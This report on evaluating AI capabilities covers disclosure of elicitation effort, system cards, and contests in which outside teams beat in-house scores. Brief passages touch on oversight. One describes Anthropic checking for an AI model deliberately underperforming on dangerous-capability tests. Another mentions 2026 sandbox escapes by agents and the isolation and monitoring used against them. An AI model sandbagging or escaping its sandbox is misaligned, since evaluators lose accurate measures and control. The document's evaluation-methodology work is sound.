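If an agent without internet access fails a test, a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the skill or only needed a manual it couldn't look up. The team that ran the test may have a good idea, because its staff have read the transcripts. Its report should give enough detail for someone else to judge how hard the team tried to elicit the capability.

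| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The team may have tested an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model |
| Filters and other safeguards | A blocked request can look like a lack of skill |
| Scaffold and prompts | The same model can score very differently in another scaffold |
| Tools and internet access | The agent may have lacked something that an attacker would have |
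| Token budget and time limits | The score may still have been rising when the runs stopped |
| Number of attempts and how the team combined them | Solving 40% of tasks on average is better than solving 40% at least once in ten tries |
| Fine-tuning, including the data | Poor demonstrations can hold a model back |
| Staff effort and methods tried | A failure after two days' work is weak evidence |
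| Failures left unfixed | An outsider may know a fix |
| Uncertainty | A few runs can't rule out a low success rate |

These details matter most when the agent fails. After a success, readers mainly need evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

### Rewriting a bare claim

Suppose a developer writes, "The model cannot break into a company network." No set of failed runs could establish that. A claim that the developer could support might read as follows, with invented figures:

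> In September 2026 we tested a helpful-only version of the model, with all filters off, on one simulated company network. The agent had a command line and common security programs but no internet access. It failed in all 60 attempts, each with a budget of 50 million tokens, so its success rate in this setup is below 5% (95% confidence). Three engineers spent four weeks improving the agent but did not fine-tune the model. The agent ran out of tokens in 22 attempts. In most of the others it forgot passwords it had found earlier, a problem we could not fix. We think a small criminal group with a commercial agent would also fail. We have not tested what a group able to retrain the model could do.

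The 5% figure only allows for bad luck in 60 runs on this network. It doesn't allow for a better scaffold or an easier network, which are probably larger sources of error. The 22 runs that exhausted their budget are a good reason to ask for a bigger one, and someone who has built agents might suggest a way to store the passwords. A reader could also accept all the measurements and still disagree with the sentence about the criminal group, since it is a judgement about attackers.

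### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a detailed checklist for this kind of reporting on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each one that applies.

Three of the criteria concern elicitation. Developers must identify the model version they tested and, if it wasn't the one they released, estimate how much the two differ in ability. They must list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to bypass them. They must also describe their prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling method. Full credit requires much more detail, including the fine-tuning data and the limits on tokens or time.

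McCaslin and colleagues' sample text also reports staff time, with six researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks. None of the 28 criteria calls for a list of unfixed failures, but METR's guidelines do, through summaries of failed test runs.

STREAM also covers results under other test conditions. In an invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard setup and 52.6% with a better scaffold. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets a larger budget and the testers keep the best of five answers. A developer that published only the 47.3% would hide how much the score depends on the setup.

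A poor test can still earn full marks, because STREAM assesses only how well a developer describes its tests.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Counting partial credit, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

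One of their examples shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score the reports differently, though they let the companies comment on the assessments. The reports date from spring 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current practice.

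### The case for withholding details

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may leave out elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. The security argument for withholding a scaffold that gets a model to do dangerous work is strong, since publishing it would save an attacker from having to build one. An attacker could also use a precise list of unfixed failures to decide what to work on. The number of attempts and the hours that staff worked seem much harder to misuse.

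STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the public report. The reliability of the confirmation depends on the body's access, time and independence. A developer could also run the same model in a strong public scaffold and publish both scores. If its secret scaffold scored lower, readers would have reason to doubt the elicitation.

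Some evaluators withhold the model's name. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe their agent's scaffold, tools and scoring but call the models they tested as agents "A" and "B". That suits their aim of improving test methods, but readers can't use the results to judge a particular model.

### System cards from 2026

Developers usually publish their test results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's recent cards are informative about model versions. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, for example, it reported that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained version refused. With both results, readers can distinguish what the model can do from what it will do.

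Anthropic also checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 had held back in tests of dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi quotes the description of this check in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions, the final version, and a helpful-only version. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. The check is useful to disclose, but it can't detect a weak scaffold or too small a budget, and the grading model can miss cases.

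Small corrections can change how a reader should interpret a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 corrects one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, which hardly matters. Six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". A reader of the original might have expected a higher score with more tokens. The corrected wording still omits how many tokens the model used, which readers would need to estimate the cost of repeating the result.

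OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes in its card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September 2026 it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A new kind of agent may draw more capability from the same model, so readers should check whether the earlier tests used a comparable setup. This matters less for the card's main cybersecurity finding, because OpenAI had already placed Astra at its Critical level and better elicitation wouldn't lower that rating.

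xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the company's methods and results for each risk it assessed. xAI offers the model in two modes, one of which uses a single agent. If several agents working together can do more, a result from the single-agent mode may understate what users of the other mode could achieve.

These differences make it hard to compare developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tries to compare them in a table of what companies disclose. One entry records a developer's "environment and elicitation setup" and gives command-line and Python access as the example. Knowing that an agent had those tools is useful, but it doesn't show how large the budget was or how long anyone spent on the prompts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a way to bring published results together and track how complete the reporting is. It relies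 on the public record, so it can't fill in details that developers haven't published, such as a token budget.

### Academic papers

A more basic problem is that academic papers often test old or weak models. *Frontier Lag* covers studies in medicine, law, coding, education and science, so it is evidence about academic publishing rather than safety teams. The researchers found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, which selected 18,574 papers that had tested language models.

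To compare models, the researchers used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate a gap, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. This gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

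The size of this lag is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates. The researchers generally assumed that tests took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year, and was 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a usable date. Authors who report dates may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for all papers could be higher.

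The audit also found that authors rarely describe their settings. Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2%) stated whether that mode was on. In a broader check, only about 1% of the full-text papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Yet the researchers estimate that just over half of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

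Some of these papers may still be right. The researchers didn't repeat any tests with better models, and an author who didn't report a setting may still have chosen it well. They also found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones. But a safety team should check which model a paper tested, when and how, before citing it as evidence that current AI can't do something.

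### METR's closing declaration

Even a complete report can't list the good ideas that nobody on the team had. METR's closing declaration addresses this problem as well as the safety margin. When evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, METR takes this to mean that another team is unlikely to improve significantly on their test score.

A footnote makes this less demanding. Evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might still produce such a gain within a week.

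Under the footnote, a gain from a newly invented technique wouldn't make the declaration false, though it would show that the score was too low. A gain from a documented setting, such as keeping a model's reasoning between steps, would count against the declaration. The evaluators might honestly not have known about the setting, but they should have found it in their research. An inexperienced team can easily say that it knows of no improvements, so the declaration means more from people with a record of getting good results from models.

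Outsiders can't directly verify what the team knows, but a reviewer with the transcripts can check the work behind the declaration. METR asks the reviewer to confirm that none of the failures counted against the agent was spurious, and that the team had an acceptable reason for leaving each one, such as having tried and failed to fix it during development, or having seen it only in the final test. The reviewer could also ask which promising ideas the team didn't have time to try. A government institute with enough access could do all this, but someone with only the public report could not.

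One of two checks METR would ideally add after the evaluation is to have another team try to beat the score. If that team fails, its failure is stronger evidence if it tried different ideas from the first team. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable setup exists, and each team would find one 70% of the time if it does. The chance that one exists falls to 23% after the first team fails, and to 8% after an independent second team fails. If the second team only repeats the first team's ideas, the chance stays close to 23%. The second team should also use the same model version and tasks. If it allows ten times as many tokens, a higher score may only show that the original token limit was too low.

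A team's projections can be compared with later results. Suppose a team measures a score of 39% and adds a margin of 8 points to project 47%. If the best agent a year later gets 45% from the same model, the margin was large enough, but a score of 60% would mean it was too small. The result comes too late for the original decision, but a series of such comparisons would show whether the team's margins are usually adequate. The developer would have to keep the old model available, and the tasks would have to stay out of its training data.

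The declaration would be easier to test if METR defined "easy" and "dramatically". A team could define them itself by writing, for example, "We do not expect three engineers with our access and budget to raise the score from 39% to more than 55% in a month." If such a group reached 60% in that time, the prediction would be wrong, whatever the first team had known.

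## Why outside teams often find more

In March 2025 Palisade Research opened two capture-the-flag contests to anyone with an AI agent. Palisade had already built hacking agents, and wanted to know whether many outside teams could get better performance from current models than one organisation's staff could. Petrov and Volkov organised the contests with Hack The Box, a company that hosts security competitions. The prize pool was $7,500.

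### The two contests

The first contest, AI vs. Humans, ran for 48 hours from 14 March. Its 20 challenges covered cryptography and reverse engineering, and agents could work on all of them locally. Palisade aimed to make them hard enough that ReAct&Plan, the agent from its InterCode-CTF work, would solve about half. Six AI teams entered seven agents, two of them Palisade's.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, is a large annual event. It ran from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only one came back. Palisade also entered three agents of its own.

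| Agent | Entrant | First contest (of 20) | Second contest (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a security company | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code with a CTF prompt | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A frontier AI developer | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | Independent | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Independent | 14 | – |
| ReAct&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 |

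CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 challenges in the first contest, while the organisers' table lists four of seven agents with that score.

Petrov and Volkov blame their poor results in the second contest on their scaffolds, which they had not designed to interact with remote machines. About two-thirds of the challenges required such interaction. But roughly 20 didn't, and Palisade's best agent solved only five challenges, so some of the rest were probably too hard for it.

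The agents' rankings depend heavily on which teams are included. More than half of the registered teams in each contest never solved anything, and some presumably never tried.

| Agent and contest | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with at least one solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, first contest | 20 | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| CAI, second contest | 859 | Top 11% | Top 22% |
| Palisade's Claude Code, second contest | 2,496 | Top 31% | Top 62% |

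Petrov and Volkov give CAI's second result as top 10% and top 21%. In the last row, an agent that solved 5 of 62 challenges made the top third, though most teams that solved anything beat it, so the registered-team figure is generous. Counting only teams with a solve is a little too strict, because it leaves out teams that tried and failed. A later Hack The Box contest, NeuroGrid, allows a better comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the analysis covers the 958 of 1,337 human teams and 120 of 156 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge.

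CAI's rank also depends on when its developers switched it off. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, report that they stopped it after about three hours in both contests. It was 22nd in the second contest when they stopped it, and hundreds of human teams then overtook it. A longer run might not have helped much. Anthropic describes a contest between technology companies in which Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

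### Did the outsiders do better?

Petrov and Volkov write that the crowd's performance "wildly exceeded our initial expectations" and conclude that crowdsourced elicitation is promising. But the first contest is weak evidence that outsiders elicit more, because Palisade's own Claude Code entry also solved 19. Only Palisade's older agent fell behind, and an in-house team could have closed that gap by trying Claude Code, which Anthropic had released the month before.

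Palisade also underestimated an agent it already had. It expected ReAct&Plan to solve about ten challenges, but the agent solved 14, so almost half of the gap between ten and 19 came from that agent rather than from outsiders.

The agents may also have run on different models. The 2024 version of ReAct&Plan used GPT-4o and o1-preview, while CAI's developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their own tests on the same platform. Petrov and Volkov don't list which model each entry used, so it is unclear how much of the five-challenge gap came from the scaffold.

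Another complication is the *best-of-many effect*. The highest of several scores will usually be above average, even if all the teams are equally good. Suppose seven agents each have a 70% chance of solving each of 20 challenges. On average, each agent will solve 14, but the best of the seven will solve nearly 17. An organiser who compared that winner with a single, equally good in-house agent would typically see a gap of almost three challenges, due entirely to luck.

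Luck can't explain the results of the first contest. An agent with a true success rate of 70% would solve 19 or more tasks less than 1% of the time, and four of the seven agents did so. Luck matters more when one entrant is far ahead of the others. The best score is still the relevant one for a safety test, because there will also be many attackers and they can copy whatever works. But an organiser should rerun the winning agent on new tasks before relying on its score. It is also fairer to compare the best outside agent with the best in-house agent, and here the two are tied.

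The tie may hide real differences. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) discusses a single challenge that AI couldn't solve, so 19 was in effect the highest possible score. Imperturbable's developer reached it after 17 hours, mostly spent adjusting prompts for Claude Code and EnIGMA. He told the model to inspect each task carefully and not to guess flags from their likely wording. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on a custom scaffold and got the same score. The extra time may have helped on harder challenges, where CAI solved four times as many as Palisade's Claude Code, though that comparison is also unfair because Palisade had trouble with remote machines.

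The second contest can't settle the matter because CAI was the only outside entry. It mainly shows that a team that builds its agents for one kind of task can do badly on another.

A proper test would give in-house and outside teams the same model, token budget and unseen challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) comes closer to this. It compared four agents that received the same information about each challenge and ran on Claude models. One was a proprietary agent that had done well at NeuroGrid. But the agents were already finished, and their developers may have put in very different amounts of work.

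### What $7,500 bought

The $7,500 prize pool covers only a small part of the work behind the scores, though Petrov and Volkov present it as a sign of how cheap crowdsourcing is. CAI's 500 hours would cost $50,000 at the sample budget's flat rate of $100 an hour, and the team won $750. Imperturbable's 17 hours would cost $1,700. Entrants also paid for model usage, Hack The Box provided the challenges, and Palisade's staff ran the event. Not all of this counts as a cost of the contest, since Alias Robotics was building CAI anyway.

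An organiser can't rely on people to donate that work. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. Palisade also invited three research groups and two frontier developers, and one of each accepted. The other outside entrants approached Palisade themselves.

Larger prizes may help. NeuroGrid offered its top three teams $50,000 in AI credits (0ca, 2025, *Neurogrid CTF*) and attracted far more AI entrants. But it took place eight months later, when agents were better and more people had them, so the prize may not be the main reason for the increase.

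Contests provide almost free data on how long people take to solve challenges, whereas the human baselines in the sample budget cost $120,000. Petrov and Volkov used the times from Cyber Apocalypse to estimate that AI could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. Contest times are rougher than paid baselines, because Hack The Box measures from when someone first opens a challenge to when they submit the flag, which would include any breaks.

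### One team's assumptions

Better evidence that outsiders can find more comes from cases where a published score later rose. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its developers built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly, and assumed that one scaffold would suit many models.

In late 2025, CORE-Agent scored 42% on CORE-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5. Within about a week, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, submitted a scaffold that used Claude Code, and the same model scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's team checked his result and corrected faults in nine tasks. In most of these, the scoring code had rejected valid answers, some because the agent had used a method nobody had anticipated. The final score was 95%.

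The higher-scoring Claude Code run also cost less. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists it at $87, compared with $153 and $169 for the two CORE-Agent runs that scored 42%.

Carlini was outside the benchmark's team, but he works at Anthropic, which makes both Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. The case therefore shows the value of a second team more clearly than the value of independence. Claude Code also isn't always the better choice, since with the older Opus 4.1 it scored 42% and CORE-Agent scored 51%. The benchmark's team suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones, or that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code.

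METR found no such gain when it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on its own tasks. It had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 either. This is probably because METR was already using a simple agent loop that suited the model. How much an outside team can add depends on how good the first team's agent was, which the first team can't easily judge itself.

A developer may also assume that an attacker will use only the developer's model. Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined models from three companies to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 propose up to 29 answers to each puzzle, using written reasoning, pictures of the puzzle or code. Three copies of GPT-5.2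 then read all the reasoning and choose two answers to submit.

ARC Prize confirmed a score of 72.9% on puzzles Land had never seen, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the next entry on the leaderboard. Because the three models could solve different puzzles, the 18.7-point difference isn't the elicitation gap of any one model. But a real attacker can combine models too, and evaluators who test only a single model will miss this.

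### Money and time

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro and $1.90 for the ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 52.9%. Much of the gain probably came from making more attempts. On the public puzzles, a simple majority vote among the proposed answers would have solved 120 of 167 test grids, and the judging step raised this to 128. These are Land's own figures, and his paper has not been peer reviewed. He says newer models had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost by the time the official results came out.

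METR found something similar in early 2025 with *kernels*, the low-level programs that do a model's basic calculations. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so the ability to write them affects how much AI could speed up AI research. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had introduced 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster version of a given program. The best result on each task from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 gave an average speed-up of only 1.05 times.

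METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports a speed-up of 1.81 times with the same three models. METR's agent cut running time by about 45%, compared with about 5% for the original setup. The agent made up to 300 attempts at each problem, eight at a time, and started new attempts from the more successful earlier ones. It also received documentation for the programming languages used to write kernels. METR spent about four engineer-weeks on the project and up to $35 per problem, while the original study spent around $1 per problem.

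Some of the difference may come from changes to the benchmark, since METR removed 45 tasks for quality reasons, added 14 harder ones and changed how it measured speed. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, discusses METR's filters and enlarges many of the problems to make the timings more informative. The original study also focused on whether the code was correct rather than on overall speed, so the team METR outperformed had not been trying its hardest to make the code fast.

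METR didn't reach the models' limit either. Performance was still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, and METR estimates that frontier developers spend around five engineer-years on this kind of optimisation for each new model design. It argues that the effort put into an evaluation should be proportional to what the work is worth. Four weeks is very little by that standard, but it was enough to overturn the earlier result.

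Evaluators may also get less than four weeks before a release, and Land worked on his system for several months. However, he developed it on older models and added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 only in December 2025, in time to submit it on the 15th. An in-house team can likewise keep a strong scaffold ready and adapt it in the short period before a release.

### Missing specialist skill

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had such a system ready when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had found that the model did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on capture-the-flag challenges and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without help. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that GPT-5 did much better in XBOW's system than any earlier model. It passed 79% of the company's own benchmark,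 compared with 55% for a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. When XBOW repeated a live demonstration with GPT-5, the system broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

XBOW credits its results to tools that its security specialists and AI engineers designed together. The programs that human testers use are hard for a language model to operate, so XBOW built simpler versions. It also had different agents look for different kinds of weakness, and a coordinator decided what to examine next. Designing this requires knowing how professional testers work, and a general evaluation team may not have anyone with that knowledge.

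XBOW has an interest in showing that its product brings out hidden abilities, and the two companies didn't run the same test. The 55% and 79% compare two sets of models inside XBOW's system, so they don't measure how much the system adds to GPT-5. The stronger evidence is that OpenAI found GPT-5 and o3 about equal, while XBOW got little out of o3 and a great deal out of GPT-5. OpenAI's test may have missed an improvement that matters to someone with good tools. OpenAI allowed for this in its *GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the results as likely lower bounds, and de Moor and Ziegler quote that description.

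### Weak incentives

A developer whose tests find a dangerous capability may have to delay a product, so its staff have less reason to keep testing after a low score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues go further and accuse major developers of playing down their models' hacking abilities. They point to their own agent, which did better than the developers' claims would suggest.

A low score is poor evidence of a developer's motive, because it could equally come from a small budget or a missing tool. Alias Robotics also benefits if people believe that its agent reveals what developers hide. None of these cases shows that a developer chose a weak setup to stay below a danger threshold. OpenAI, for one, reported an unwelcome result when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level.

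The incentive still matters, and a reviewer could look for its effects by comparing how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities with how it tests for results it can advertise. If the developer gives the model many attempts and its best scaffold on a programming benchmark, but one attempt and a basic scaffold on a cyber test, it should have to explain why.

Outside teams such as contest entrants and security vendors have their own incentive to score highly, which makes them useful for elicitation but less reliable as judges of their own results. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe CAI as mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision, but Petrov and Volkov describe the contest it entered as being for fully autonomous agents. At NeuroGrid, 0ca solved no challenges by hand but encouraged the agents to try something new when they gave up. That encouragement is legitimate in a test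 of what a person with an agent can do, but it would inflate the results of a test of what the agent can do alone.

### Tools that didn't exist yet

Testers sometimes miss a capability because the tools that would reveal it don't exist yet. An extra month of testing or a more sceptical reviewer wouldn't help in these cases. ReAct&Plan was the best of Palisade's agent designs in December 2024, but by March 2025 a commercial product with a short prompt could beat it. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new agent frameworks and elicitation methods from third parties among the developments that can change what a released model can do. The developer has to retest the old model when better tools appear, or add a safety margin in advance to allow for them.

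### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Outsiders usually work through the public service, which caused Land two problems that a developer's staff would not have had. For the official run, OpenAI's privacy setting disabled the tools that let the model run its code and correct it, so he had to replace part of his system with a weaker version. In his own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors.

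Developers can also train the model. METR tried this on a modest scale for kernels, using OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best solutions its agents had found. This closed almost all of the gap to the newer o3-mini on the hardest tasks, though METR warns that the sample was small. A developer can go further by training a model to work well with a particular scaffold, which *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes as a systematic advantage over outsiders. In 2024, METR also found that the developer's own training had improved GPT-4's performance far more than METR's later changes to the agent did.

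Outsiders have the advantage mostly in prompts, tools and scaffolds, which anyone with a good idea can improve. The developer has most of the control over refusals, hidden reasoning and further training. At least one entrant in Palisade's first contest came from a frontier developer and did as well as anyone else.

### Do open contests spread dangerous techniques?

An organiser who pays people to find better ways of hacking with AI should expect some of those methods to become public. Alias Robotics released CAI as open-source software, and 0ca published the full record of every attempt from NeuroGrid, so attackers can learn from both.

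Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues defend openness by arguing that small companies also need to find their own weaknesses, and that hiding what AI can do leaves defenders unprepared. This is a reasonable argument for cyber tools, which defenders use every day, but it doesn't show that defenders benefit more than attackers. Alias Robotics also gains customers and attention from the release.

METR published its kernel agent's scores, the tasks and the best solutions, but withheld the agent's code "out of proliferation concerns", even though it believed that releasing the code was unlikely to speed up frontier developers. Contest entrants could similarly give their agents to the organiser, who would publish only the scores. This secrecy would probably deter some of the people who enter to build a reputation.

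Hundreds of capture-the-flag contests already take place each year, so adding an AI track to one may not increase the risk by much. But there is no comparable tradition of public contests in causing biological harm, and a successful entry could itself be dangerous, so any such work should stay with a small number of vetted people.

The sandbox escapes of 2026 raise a security objection to contests that Palisade had less reason to consider in 2025. Entrants run agents on their own machines, where an organiser can't easily enforce the isolation and live monitoring that Anthropic now expects from outside evaluators. The organiser could instead require entrants to submit their agents, then run them all in one secure environment. This would cost more but make the scores easier to compare.

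### Bounties, second teams and embedded evaluators

A developer can bring in outsiders by offering an elicitation bounty, hiring a second team to try to beat the first team's score, or letting an outside organisation's staff work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

| | Bounty | Second team | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ideas | Many, if enough teams enter | One more set | One more set, perhaps influenced by the developer's staff |
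| Access to the model | Usually the public version | Whatever the developer grants | Potentially the same as the developer's staff |
| Timing | Mostly after release | Before or after release | Throughout development |
| Secrecy | Difficult | A contract can require it | A contract can require it |
| Main risk | Nobody good enters | The team repeats the first team's ideas | The evaluators lose their independence |

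Bounties are best at catching one team's mistaken assumptions, and an organiser can rerun a bounty when new tools appear. They don't help much when the testing period before release is short, since few developers would give an unreleased model to a crowd. Embedded evaluators help with limited access and short testing periods, and can watch for signs that staff have stopped looking too early. A second team is probably the best choice for testing dangerous biology capabilities, because the developer can pick specialists and keep the work confidential.

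Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* expects bounties to produce only a small number of new insights and treats them as a backup to auditing and expert testing. That seems about right for elicitation. If nobody beats the in-house score, the score may be close to the best the model can do, or the prize may have been too small to interest anyone capable. An organiser should therefore publish how many teams made a serious attempt and roughly how long they spent.

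The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried a version that avoids some of these problems. In November 2024 it launched a bounty for new evaluations and agent scaffolds, and it extended the deadline because interest was higher than expected. AISI offered to license scaffolds that improved performance so that it could use them in its own tests, including on models that the outsiders who built them never see.

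Whatever the format, the organiser has to avoid rewarding luck. Suppose an in-house agent solves 40% of 100 tasks and a bounty offers a prize for solving 50. If 50 teams enter agents that are no better than the in-house one, the best will solve about 51 by chance, so someone will probably win. The organiser can prevent this by rerunning the leading agents on tasks that no entrant has seen, with the same model and token budget for each.
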